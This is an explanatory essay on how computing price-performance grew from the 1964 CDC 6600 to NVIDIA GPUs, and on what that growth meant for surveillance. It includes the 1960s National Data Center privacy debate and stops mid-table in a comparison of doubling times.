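# Growth in computing power from the CDC 6600 to modern GPUs and its effect on surveillance and inference

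## How the speed and cost of computing are measured

Computing power is the rate at which a machine can do arithmetic. In 1964 the fastest computer in the world, the CDC 6600, did about three million arithmetic operations a second and cost millions of dollars. A single AI chip now does about a quadrillion (a million billion) a second, though on less precise numbers, and sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Over the same sixty years, governments and companies learned to make images from radar echoes, to pick one face out of millions of photographs, to reconstruct a person's movements from phone records and, most recently, to guess who wrote an anonymous text.

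Much surveillance law, and some military strategy, dates from a time when watching took a lot of labour. Police could follow one suspect's car for a day, but hardly every car in a city for a year, and a navy could rely on the size of the ocean to hide its submarines. Whether cheaper computing has changed this depends on how far the cost of computing has fallen, which is hard to measure, and on whether computing was what had limited surveillance.

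### Operations per second

Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. Speed is the number of these steps per second, written FLOP/s. Each prefix is a thousand times the one before, from mega (a million) through giga, tera and peta to exa (a billion billion).

Most of the heavy work on modern chips consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying a table of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes 2mkn operations, by the counting rule in *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training language models. The factor of 2 is there because each step is a multiplication followed by an addition. Multiplying two 100-by-100 tables therefore takes two million operations. The CDC 6600 would have needed about two-thirds of a second for this, while a chip running at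 one petaFLOP/s would in theory need two billionths of a second.

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a machine's hardware allows, calculated from its design. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, has 13.79 million cores (separate processing units) that each run at 1.55 billion cycles a second, and its official peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s implies 128 operations per core per cycle. Sustained speed is the speed a machine reaches on a real task, so it varies by task. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), TOP500's announcement of its twice-yearly supercomputer ranking, reports 2.198 exaFLOP/s, or 80% of peak, on Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of linear equations. On HPCG, a test closer to the scattered data access of much scientific work, LineShine reached 0.022 exaFLOP/s, less than 1% of peak. Both scores were unchanged in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer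 LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

AI work tends to fall between those extremes. Most of it runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once and were originally made for video games. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the main training run of a large language model on 6,144 GPUs, each with a peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s. The chips did useful arithmetic at 21% of that rate in steady running, and at 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart. Of the 21.9 days, 77% went into progress that the final model kept, and crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster took up the rest. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives roughly 14% of the peak rate.

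Smaller projects can use a larger share of their chips' peak speed. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of five Romanian language models for which four GPUs performed about 9 × 10²¹ operations in 59 days, or 45% of peak. The smallest model used the chips least efficiently, because fixed overheads such as moving data and synchronising the chips took up a larger share of each step. Estimates of what an agency could compute will therefore be too high if they are based on a data sheet, often several times too high.

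### Precision

Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a machine uses to store each number. Arithmetic with fewer bits takes less computing work but is less exact. BF16, a popular 16-bit format, uses only 8 bits for a number's significant digits, compared with 24 in the standard 32-bit format (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*). BF16 can therefore represent every whole number up to 256, but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 in this format gives 256, so a program that used it to count passers-by one at a time would never count past 256.

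Neural networks mostly shrug off errors of this size. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) contrasts them with scientific simulation and financial modelling, where small errors can spoil the result. Chip makers have followed the money. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of GPUs, gives these peak speeds for one chip of its current Rubin generation:

| Bits per number | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) |
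|---|---|
| 64 | 33 |
| 32 | 130 |
| 16 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 17,500 |
| 4 | 35,000 |

The same chip is a thousand times faster at the bottom of the table than at the top. The big jump between 32 and 16 bits comes mainly from circuits that only multiply small matrices of low-precision numbers. A newer chip can also be slower than an older one at some precisions. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026), which concerns computers for correcting telescope optics, gives the 64-bit peak of NVIDIA's B300 as about 1.2 teraFLOP/s, a small fraction of the earlier B200's. Agullo and colleagues hope that their field will stop quoting bare FLOP/s, which is understandable when the figures vary this much.

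### Memory bandwidth

A chip can only work on numbers that have reached it. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move to and from its memory each second, and for many tasks this sets the pace:

speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a processor with a peak of 1 teraFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes a second. Dividing the peak by the bandwidth gives 20 operations per byte, and a program that does fewer than that on each byte it fetches leaves the arithmetic circuits idle some of the time. Adding up a long list of 32-bit numbers takes one operation for every four bytes, so the processor can manage only 12.5 gigaFLOP/s, or 1.25% of its peak. Doubling the peak would not make the addition any faster.

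Language models run into this limit when they generate text. They produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory again, which leaves the arithmetic units idle (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). With a single user and 16-bit numbers, the chip performs about one operation per byte fetched. A Rubin chip moves 19.2 terabytes a second, so it would reach about 19 teraFLOP/s out of a possible 4,000, or half a percent. Operators partly overcome this by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each number it fetches in more calculations. Searching a very large file for one record runs into the same limit if the machine reads each entry once and makes only a quick comparison.

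### Price-performance and doubling time

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chip market, puts the 2025 price of NVIDIA's H100 at $26,000. The chip's peak 16-bit speed is about 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), so a dollar bought about 38 billion FLOP/s.

Better hardware is only one reason a computing task gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes it from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how few operations a method needs to reach a given result. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a two-hundredfold fall. According to the paper, hardware price-performance was doubling about every two years, which explains a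 factor of four over those four years. Most of the remaining fiftyfold fall presumably came from better methods. For the same reason, a fall in the cost of recognising a face with surveillance software does not measure progress in chips.

To compare rates of growth over different periods, it helps to convert them into a doubling time, the number of years a growing quantity takes to double:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

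Here t is the number of years elapsed and ln is the natural logarithm. If price-performance rises a thousandfold in 20 years, then T = 20 × 0.693 / 6.908, or 2.0 years. As a check, ten doublings in 20 years multiply price-performance by 1,024.

The formula uses only the first and last machines, so an unusually good or bad one at either end distorts the result. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fitting an exponential curve to many chips and calculating the doubling time from the curve's growth rate. It still has to use peak speeds, because no single benchmark covers GPUs from 2007 to 2025.

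### Comparing machines sixty years apart

The CDC 6600 computed with 60-bit numbers, while the headline speed of an AI chip is for numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Epoch AI corrects for such differences by multiplying each operation by its number of bits. On that scale a 60-bit operation counts as 3.75 16-bit operations, so the gain from three million operations a second to a quadrillion falls from about 330 million times to about 90 million. This still favors the modern chip, because Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that halving the bits usually doubles the speed at the low end of the scale, whereas moving to 64-bit arithmetic reduces it by a factor of sixteen or more. On the Rubin chip, going from 16 to 64 bits reduces the speed by a factor of 120. They also object to "Huang's law", a popular measure of NVIDIA's progress, because it moves from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic over the period it covers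 and shows nearly twice the growth they find.

Prices are hard to compare too. The millions of dollars that a laboratory paid in 1964 bought a whole computer, while $26,000 for an H100 buys a component that has to be installed in a server. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) compares a $30,000 server with the four processors inside it, which cost $22,000, so the server costs 36% more. The comparison leaves out electricity, which the paper puts at around a tenth of the hardware cost. Many AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates prices from reported deals. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which understates what an outside buyer would pay.

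The measured cost of computing also depends on whether it is rented or bought. In 2015 Amazon rented out a 97.5 gigaFLOP/s machine for about $1.17 an hour. Over three years that comes to $316 per gigaFLOP/s, against roughly $3 for someone who bought GPUs, according to AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices*. Part of this hundredfold gap comes from the hardware, since the rented machine used ordinary processors, which cost at least $11 per gigaFLOP/s to buy. The purchase price is also in doubt, because data that AI Impacts collected later implied that a gigaFLOP/s had cost less than $1 since 2008. The group said it could not explain the conflict.

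Adjusting for inflation makes little difference over a few years but a large one over six decades, because US consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1964. Epoch AI finds that price-performance grew by 49% a year over the three years to the end of 2025 after adjusting for consumer prices, and by 45% without the adjustment. The result also depends on the price index used, and an index of computer prices would cancel out the fall being measured. Del Sozzo and colleagues report unadjusted dollars and leave the choice of index to the reader.

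These errors can multiply, so any exact figure for how much cheaper computing has become since 1964 is unreliable. Doubling times are less sensitive to such errors. A millionfold gain over 40 years means a doubling every 2.0 years, and if the true gain was ten times smaller, the doubling time rises only to 2.4 years.

### Where computing enters surveillance

Surveillance has four steps. A sensor captures a signal, a storage medium holds it, a computer makes it usable or searches it, and a person studies the result. The slowest step limits the output, much as bandwidth limits a chip. If an agency can photograph and store 10,000 scenes a day, process 100 and have its analysts study 1,000, a computer a thousand times faster would raise its output only tenfold, from 100 scenes to 1,000. The analysts would then be the limit, and faster chips would help only if software took over some of their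 work.

Sometimes human attention is the scarce step from the start. A thousand street cameras record 24,000 hours of video a day, and watching all of it live, one screen per person, would take 3,000 eight-hour shifts. Software that can watch the video greatly reduces this work, but if it flags one hour in a hundred for a person to check, the checking still takes 30 shifts a day. Cheaper computing helps much less when capture or storage is the scarce step, because it cannot recover a number plate that no camera photographed or a tape that someone has wiped. The steps do overlap a little, since heavy computation can sometimes extract a usable observation from a poor recording. The word "sensing" covers both recording a signal and making an observation from it.

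Engineers and investigators use "inference" to mean different things. To an engineer, it means running a trained model, as when a chip produces the next word of a reply. To an investigator, it means working out a fact that nobody observed directly, such as that a phone probably belongs to someone who lives at the address where it spends every night. A detective can do this with a paper map, and not every use of a model involves it. "Running a model" is a plainer name for the engineer's meaning, so "inference" can be kept for the investigator's.

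The effect of cheaper computing on any kind of surveillance depends on which step was scarce before computing became cheap. If it was computation, or human attention that software could replace, faster chips should have led to more surveillance and strained the legal rules and military plans that relied on surveillance being expensive. If it was capturing or storing data, the change owes more to better sensors, cheaper disks or the habit of carrying a phone, and faster chips may have made little difference.

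## The CDC 6600 and what it could do in 1964

A small team at Control Data Corporation, led by the engineer Seymour Cray, built the CDC 6600 in a laboratory in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin. The project began in the summer of 1960, and the company delivered the first machine in October 1964. In *Parallel operation in the Control Data 6600*, Cray's colleague Thornton (1964) attributed its speed to faster circuits and to parallel operation, which meant working on several instructions at once. The faster circuits used a new silicon transistor, which let the machine run at 10 million cycles a second (10 MHz).

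### Ten units and a scoreboard

The central processor did the heavy arithmetic on 60-bit numbers. Of its ten functional units, two multiplied, one divided, one added floating-point numbers, one added whole numbers, and the rest handled shifts, logic, counting and jumps within the program. A floating-point addition took four cycles and a multiplication ten. A processor that finished each instruction before starting the next would have needed 60 cycles for five additions and four multiplications. The 6600 could do them in 20 because the adder and both multipliers ran at the same time.

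Running instructions in parallel works only if they do not interfere with one another. A set of circuits called the scoreboard kept track of which units were busy and which registers (small, fast stores inside the processor) each instruction would read or write. *Parallel Operation in the Control Data 6600* (Chen and Wang, 2005) describes the conflicts the scoreboard had to resolve. If two instructions needed the same unit or the same result register, the scoreboard held back the later one until the earlier one had finished. If an instruction needed a number that another unit was still computing, it went to its own unit and waited there. An instruction that finished early could not overwrite a register until every earlier instruction that needed the old value had read it. To compute (a + b) × (c × d), for instance, the processor started the addition and one multiplication a cycle apart, then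 sent the last multiplication to the second multiplier, where it waited for both results.

The units also needed a steady supply of instructions and numbers. A buffer held up to 32 instructions, so a short loop could run without fetching them from memory again. The memory had 32 banks, with consecutive addresses in different banks. Each bank took a microsecond per access, but the processor could start fetching a new word every cycle because the banks worked in turn.

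The central processor had no direct connection to input and output devices. Ten peripheral processors read cards and tapes, drove the printers and moved data in and out of central memory, and one of them controlled the whole system. They were economical because they shared a single set of arithmetic circuits, which served each for one cycle in ten. Together they could sustain about 50 million bits a second, according to Thornton, enough to fill the central memory in a sixth of a second.

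### What the speed figures count

Published speeds for the 6600 differ by a factor of more than twenty, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 10 million a second | Instructions of any kind, at the highest rate the clock allowed |
| 4.5 megaFLOP/s | Additions and multiplications, at peak |
| 3 megaFLOP/s | Arithmetic, with some allowance for memory delays |
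| 3 million a second | Instructions of any kind, presumably in ordinary programs |
| 0.36 to 0.48 megaFLOP/s | Arithmetic measured on Linpack |

The processor could start at most one instruction per cycle, or 10 million a second, the figure given in Dr. Dobb's *Control Data 6600*. Claims of 10 megaFLOP/s probably confuse instructions with floating-point operations, since the arithmetic units could not have run that fast. The University of Edinburgh's *Performance* bases its peak of 4.5 megaFLOP/s on the example above, in which nine operations take 20 cycles, or two microseconds. That figure assumes that every number is already in a register.

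Thornton gives typical memory traffic as 250 million bits a second, or about 4.2 million words. The innermost step of Linpack multiplies one number by a constant and adds the result to another, so it fetches two words and stores one for every two operations. At Thornton's rate, the 6600 could do this at about 2.8 megaFLOP/s, close to the usual figure of three. The Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign* gives the speed as three million *instructions* a second, which is slower than three megaFLOP/s because many instructions only fetch data or jump to another part of the program.

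Measured speeds are much lower than the peak. Dongarra (2001), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, lists the 6600 at 0.48 megaFLOP/s with one Fortran compiler and 0.36 with another. The test solves 100 equations in 100 unknowns, which takes about 687,000 operations by Dongarra's formula, 2n³/3 + 2n². The 6600 therefore needed 1.4 seconds with the better compiler and reached 11% of its peak. This is not fairly comparable with LineShine's 80% on the modern version of Linpack, because the modern rules allow owners to enlarge the problem and tune the software, while the small test's rules allow no changes to the program. Linpack dates from the 1970s, so the 6600 results come from ageing machines with later compilers. A skilled programmer using machine instructions could no doubt have achieved higher speeds, but most Fortran programs in 1964 probably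 ran no faster than these results.

Sources disagree about how much faster the CDC 6600 was than earlier computers. The Computer History Museum says it was almost ten times faster than any of them. A museum tour script reproduced in Thelen's *Control Data Corporation, CDC-6600 & 7600* says it was about three times as fast as IBM's Stretch, the previous record holder.

### Price and buyers

Sources also disagree on the price. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL) surveyed American computers in 1964. One part of the survey, catalogued as *CCC 6B4 TRAINER* (1964) after the first machine in it, puts a typical 6600 system at $7 million to $8 million. Dr. Dobb's gives $7 million to $10 million, depending on options. According to michalbrennek's *CDC 6600*, a personal research file, the full system at the Livermore weapons laboratory cost $7 million, and the much lower figure of $2.37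 million was the price of the processor cabinet alone.

A personal file is weak evidence, but the rents support the same conclusion. BRL's figures imply that about 46 months' rent on a 6600 equaled its purchase price. At that ratio, a $2.37 million machine would rent for about $51,000 a month. Computers and Automation's *Digital Computer Census* (1962) listed the 6600 at $120,000 a month at the end of 1962, with one on order and none installed, and Control Data's smaller 3600 at $52,000. The lower purchase price is better for comparison with a bare GPU, and the higher one for comparison with a working installation.

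Control Data sold about 100 machines, according to the Computer History Museum and Dr. Dobb's, though Thelen, who worked for the company from 1966 to 1972, cites a count of 50. The only customer in BRL's 1964 entry is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories. The entry lists nuclear physics and weather forecasting as possible uses, the latter with a three-dimensional model of air flow, temperature, pressure and humidity. Universities also bought the machine. These customers wanted long calculations on modest amounts of data, which suited the 6600. Thelen used one to calculate pi to 500,000 decimal places. This took about 60 hours over a Thanksgiving weekend, and the answer would have filled only about a fifth of the memory.

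Evidence that customers used the 6600 on sensor data comes mainly from the recollections of former employees on Thelen's site. One remembers modified 6600s connected to simulation hardware at the Naval Air Development Center in Pennsylvania. Thelen describes a real-time system that Control Data first developed around the 6600 and that the aircraft maker Grumman later used for flight tests. Analysts on the ground watched measurements arrive on their screens and decided whether to continue the test. The inputs included a laser instrument that tracked the aircraft. This was sensing by computer, but only of one cooperative aircraft fitted with instruments for the purpose.

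There is less evidence that the 6600 was used for code-breaking. It had an instruction called population count, which counted the 1s in a 60-bit word. A program could compare two stretches of coded text by marking each position where they differed with a 1, then counting the 1s in one step. Thelen and his colleagues assumed that Cray had included the instruction for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. This is plausible, since Dr. Dobb's describes the top of the US intelligence establishment as Cray's customers. But neither source documents a particular 6600 breaking codes.

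### Less memory than one photograph

The central memory held 131,072 words of 60 bits. Each bit was stored in a magnetic core, a tiny ring that the machine could magnetise in either of two directions. BRL lists 7,864,320 cores, which together held about 983 kilobytes at eight bits per byte.

A black-and-white photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with one byte for the brightness of each pixel, takes up 1,000,000 bytes. That is more than the CDC 6600's memory could hold, even with no program loaded. The shortfall was larger in practice because only seven whole bytes fit into a 60-bit word, so the picture would have needed 142,858 words, 9% more than the machine had.

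A programmer could get round the lack of memory by keeping the picture on disk or tape and processing it in strips, but the arithmetic would still have been slow. A basic way to reduce noise is to replace each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours, which takes nine multiplications and eight additions. For a million pixels that comes to 17 million operations, or about 35 seconds at the 6600's better Linpack speed. At 25 pictures a second, each second of footage would have taken about 15 minutes to process. The machine had far too little memory and speed for automated watching, and the 1960s experiments in matching faces by computer relied on people to measure the photographs.

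### The National Data Center

In government records, by contrast, clerks had already turned people's answers into numbers and short codes. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a committee of social scientists chaired by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed a National Data Center in April 1965 to preserve these records and open them to researchers. The committee had found that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major sets of data, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers often did not know what data existed.

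Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, backed the plan that December. He argued that collecting the tapes in one building would achieve little unless researchers could link records from different files to see, for example, how income varied with education. Researchers can study such patterns without knowing whose records they are using, but linking files about individuals normally requires a name or number that identifies each person. Anyone who keeps that identifier can use the linked records as a dossier.

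Congress held four hearings on computers and privacy in 1966 and 1967, according to Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022). The best known was held in the House in July 1966 under Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat. An NSA draft history excerpted in flyingpenguin's *nsa top secret history of computer security* says the hearings were meant to create a "climate of concern", which they did. Time magazine reported that Gallagher and others saw the centre as a "computerized fact vampire" that would feed on some 20 government bureaus. The centre's supporters did badly, Kraus writes, because they could not explain how it would differ from a system for compiling files on individuals. Dunn later called the original report's neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight", but had claimed in a memo at the time to be baffled by what had started the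 row.

Few critics accused the planners of bad intentions. Gallagher worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by", once officials had added tax, credit, health, school and police records. The author Vance Packard told the hearing that an American Big Brother might be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". Gallagher later listed five dangers: errors in the data, distortion through technical faults, misuse by staff, misuse by people with remote access, and breaches of confidentiality rules.

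Remote access created a new danger, because an intruder might not have to enter the building. This danger came with time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once and was one of the two uses Thornton had in mind for the 6600. The engineer Paul Baran, whose testimony appears in *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), told the committee that everyone who worked with such systems would have to take responsibility if the industry wanted to avoid outside regulation.

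Alan Westin, a professor of public law at Columbia University, generalized these worries in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He defined privacy as the claim of people, groups and institutions to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. By this definition, a data centre can violate someone's privacy by combining existing records. A person who tells the tax office about their income and a hospital about their health has not agreed to let a third agency read the two together.

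### Could the machines have done it?

A 6600's memory had about one bit for every 25 Americans, too little to hold the nation's files, but the computer could read them from tape. The tape drives that Control Data sold with its 3600 read 120,000 characters a second, according to BRL, and a full reel held up to 23 million characters. Reading a reel took a little over three minutes, and changing it took another 20 seconds. One drive running continuously could have read 30,000 full tapes in 74 days, and ten drives could have read them in about a week. The 6600's card reader, at 1,200 cards a minute, would have needed 58 days to read the 100 million cards.

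Suppose an agency kept 200 characters on each of 200 million people, enough for a name, an address and a few dozen coded facts. The file would fill about 1,740 reels, and ten drives could read it in roughly ten hours. If the reels were in alphabetical order, a clerk could find one person's record in a few minutes by loading the right reel. Matching two such files would take one pass through both if they were already in the same order. Sorting them first would take several more passes.

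This work needs very little arithmetic. Ten drives would deliver about 6,000 records a second, so a processor running three million instructions a second could spend 500 on each record. Comparing two identification numbers takes only a handful. The tape drives, and before them the clerks who punched the cards, would have limited the speed, so a much slower and cheaper computer could have compiled the dossiers.

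The critics were therefore right that a computer of the time could assemble a file on almost anyone, but the more elaborate fears were premature. Some newspapers imagined a machine holding each citizen's whole life, including personality traits. A computer could only combine what someone had recorded, and the agencies had recorded it in incompatible ways. Theodore Woolsey, who ran the National Center for Health Statistics, thought supporters of data banks were "wildly optimistic about what is really available". Bad data would have made the centre less useful to researchers, but it could also have harmed anyone whose file contained a mistake. One newspaper pointed out that FBI files were full of unsubstantiated gossip, which a computer would have processed in the same way as census data.

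The plan failed for political reasons. In February 1967 the director of the Bureau of the Budget assured Gallagher that the centre would hold only statistical summaries and samples, which would have made it useless for looking up most individuals. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until there was a way to protect privacy. The government never built it, and the records stayed where they were. A Senate survey begun in 1966 had found more than three billion records on individuals in federal files, about 15 for each American. In 1968 *Look* magazine argued that agencies able to match one another's data already had, in effect, a data centre.

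Some of them also used computers for the purposes critics had feared. In 1970 a magazine article revealed that the Army was running a computer system for political surveillance. The Senate then began a four-year study, which found 858 federal data banks holding more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974.

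## Graphics processors and sixty years of falling prices

The CDC 6600 had too little memory and was too slow to do much with a photograph. Over the next six decades, the price of arithmetic fell by a factor of about 200 billion after inflation. Most of the gain came from machines that do many operations at once, increasingly on less precise numbers, and from factories that could mass-produce them. Faster circuits account for only a small part.

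### Ten machines from 1964 to 2026

| Machine | Year | Bits per number | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Price | FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 60 | 4.5 million | $2.37 million to $7 million | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| CDC 7600 | late 1960s | 60 | 36 million | about $5 million | 7 |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 64 | 160 million | $7.9 million | 20 |
| Microwulf cluster | 2007 | 64 | 26 billion (measured) | $2,470 | 11 million |
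| NVIDIA C870 | 2007 | 32 | 350 billion | about $1,500 | 230 million |
| NVIDIA P100 | 2016 | 16 | 19 trillion | – | – |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 16 | 990 trillion | $26,000 | 38 billion |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 16 | 2,250 trillion | $45,000 | 50 billion |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 16 | 2,250 trillion | $55,000 | 41 billion |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 16 | 4,000 trillion | – | – |

Prices are in dollars of the time. The 6600 has two prices, one for the processor alone and one for a complete system. The cluster's figures come from Calvin University's *Microwulf*. A dash marks a chip without a firm price. The H100 price is Epoch AI's estimate, and those for the C870, B200 and B300 are calculated from the speed-to-price ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues report. Rubin, the newest chip on sale, began shipping in the third quarter of NVIDIA's financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects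 to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

### How each generation got faster

The CDC 7600, Seymour Cray's successor to the 6600, was the fastest computer in the world from about 1969 to 1975. Newer transistors and tighter packing raised the clock rate from 10 million to 36 million cycles a second, and pipelining made the machine roughly three times faster again. On the 6600, a multiplier spent ten cycles on one pair of numbers before it could accept the next. Cray divided the 7600's units into sections, like the stations of an assembly line, so a new pair could enter while earlier ones were still moving through. In the best case the machine delivered one result per cycle, though carefully written programs reached only about 10 megaFLOP/s.

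Cray then founded his own company, whose Cray-1 used vector processing. To add two lists of numbers, an ordinary processor fetches and decodes a separate instruction for every pair. A vector instruction covers a whole batch, up to 64 pairs on the Cray-1. The batch stayed in registers inside the processor, so a program could do several operations on it before sending it back to memory. The multiplier could also pass its results straight to the adder, which gave two results per cycle, or 160 million per second at 80 million cycles per second.

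Vector processing helped only programs that worked on long lists, and these often had to be rewritten first. When Argonne National Laboratory tested a Cray-1 in 1978, its programs ran one to two times as fast as on its existing IBM machine with minimal changes, and rewriting them for vectors made them another 2.5 to 10 times faster. The running time of one program, which performed a Fourier transform, a calculation also used in radar imaging, fell from 47 milliseconds to 3. The NSA bought a Cray-1 for code-breaking research.

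Control Data and Cray sold only about 80 of each of these machines, so every buyer paid a large share of the design cost. With personal computers, a manufacturer could spread the cost of designing a processor over millions of chips. By 2007 Calvin University could build a cluster from ordinary parts for $2,470. It ran Linpack at 26 gigaFLOP/s, more than twice the measured speed of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and cost an estimated $5 million. Linpack somewhat understates Deep Blue's computing power, because much of its chess work ran on special chips that Linpack does not use.

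Clock rates stalled around 2000, according to *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* in the trade publication The Next Platform, so later gains had to come from doing more in each cycle. GPUs were well suited to this because drawing a scene means doing the same calculation for millions of pixels, in any order, and gamers had already created a large market for them. In 2006 NVIDIA replaced the separate circuits for different steps of drawing with identical cores that could do general arithmetic, and its CUDA software let programmers use them for work other than graphics. Groups of cores carry out the same instruction on different numbers, so they can share the circuits that fetch and decode it.

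GPUs are among the largest chips made, and a large chip is more likely to contain a fault. NVIDIA includes spare cores so that it can switch off faulty ones and sell chips it would otherwise have to scrap. The chip inside the H100 has 18,432 cores, but the versions on sale use 16,896 or 14,592.

In 2017 NVIDIA added matrix-multiplying circuits called Tensor Cores. In each cycle, the first version multiplied two 4-by-4 tables of 16-bit numbers and added a third table to the result, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. An ordinary core does one of each. A Tensor Core also uses each number in the first two tables four times, so it needs less data for the same amount of arithmetic. Neural networks became much faster because they consist mostly of such multiplications, but programs that follow links between database records did not benefit.

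An H100 runs at just under 2 billion cycles a second, about 200 times the 6600's rate, and does roughly half a million 16-bit operations in each cycle. The 6600 did 0.45 operations per cycle. Parallel circuits therefore increased speed by a factor of about a million, compared with 200 from the faster clock. Smaller transistors made both gains possible because they switch faster and leave room for more circuits.

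The latest gains in speed come from lower precision. A circuit that multiplies shorter numbers takes up less of the chip, so more circuits fit. The drawback was already clear in 2003, when the University of Illinois built a cluster of PlayStation 2 game consoles for about $50,000. Its theoretical speed was 500 gigaFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, but the consoles had no 64-bit circuits, and 64-bit work took over 17 times as long, according to Calvin University.

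NVIDIA added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and has since gone down to 4 bits. Its claim of a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024, one version of Huang's law, is based on 19 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits on the P100 and 20,000 at 4 bits on the B200. The B200 figure applies only when half the numbers are zeros, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. At 16 bits and without skipping, the B200 does 2,250 teraFLOP/s, a 118-fold gain over the P100. Shorter numbers and skipped zeros account for the remaining factor of nine.

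### Growth rates since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues, who work at MIT's FutureTech group, collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. For each quantity they fitted the curve

quantity = a × e^(bt)

where t is the year. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, and ordinary regression then gives its slope, b. The annual growth rate is e^b − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / b. For 16-bit speed, b is about 0.484, so speed grew by 62% a year and doubled every 1.43 years.

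| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 |
| 64-bit speed, chips with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 |
| 64-bit speed, chips with few | 20% | 3.79 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 |
| Power consumption | 5% | about 15 |

Speed at 16 bits doubled every 1.43 years, or 0.70 times a year, while price doubled every 5.03 years, or 0.20 times a year. Subtracting the second rate from the first shows that price-performance, or speed per dollar, doubled 0.50 times a year, which is once every two years. A direct fit to speed per dollar gives growth of 41% a year, which is also a doubling time of two years.

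Price-performance improved more slowly for other buyers. For 64-bit arithmetic, the same subtraction gives a doubling time of about 3.5 years on chips with many 64-bit units, and the direct fit gives 14 years on chips with few. For someone who bought the fastest chip each year, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.32 years, but the price doubled every 3.39 years, so price-performance took about 2.2 years to double.

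Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8% a year, doubling about every nine years. Since 2007, GPUs have therefore reduced the cost of neural networks far more than the cost of searching very large files.

The 16-bit growth rate includes a one-time gain from the switch to shorter numbers. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the team used their 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. The price trend is the weakest part of the data. The team found prices for only 68 of the 102 chips, and the fitted curve explains 54% of the variation in price, compared with 91% for 16-bit speed.

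Earlier work by Epoch AI found 16-bit price-performance growing by 30% a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues say the gap arises because Epoch AI used a broader set of 170 devices and analysed matrix circuits separately. They also discuss a study by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, which found that the price of a teraFLOP/s fell about 24% a year, implying a doubling time of 2.5 years. That study mixed laptop, desktop and data-centre chips and left out matrix circuits. Epoch AI's newer figure of 45% a year, before adjusting for inflation, implies a doubling time of 1.9 years. Two years is a reasonable middle estimate for a buyer of AI chips.

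### From the 6600 to a modern GPU

The comparison over six decades uses three million operations a second for the 6600 and the lower price of $2.37 million, or $24.6 million in 2025 dollars. For a modern GPU, it uses 10¹⁵ operations a second and $40,000, which covers an H100 and a generous allowance for its share of a server.

6600: 3,000,000 / 24,600,000 = 0.12 FLOP/s per dollar

GPU: 10¹⁵ / 40,000 = 25,000,000,000 FLOP/s per dollar

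The gain is about 2 × 10¹¹, or 200 billion. That is roughly 38 doublings in 61 years, at about 1.6 years each. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Comparison | Gain per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 |
| $7 million for a complete 6600 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 |
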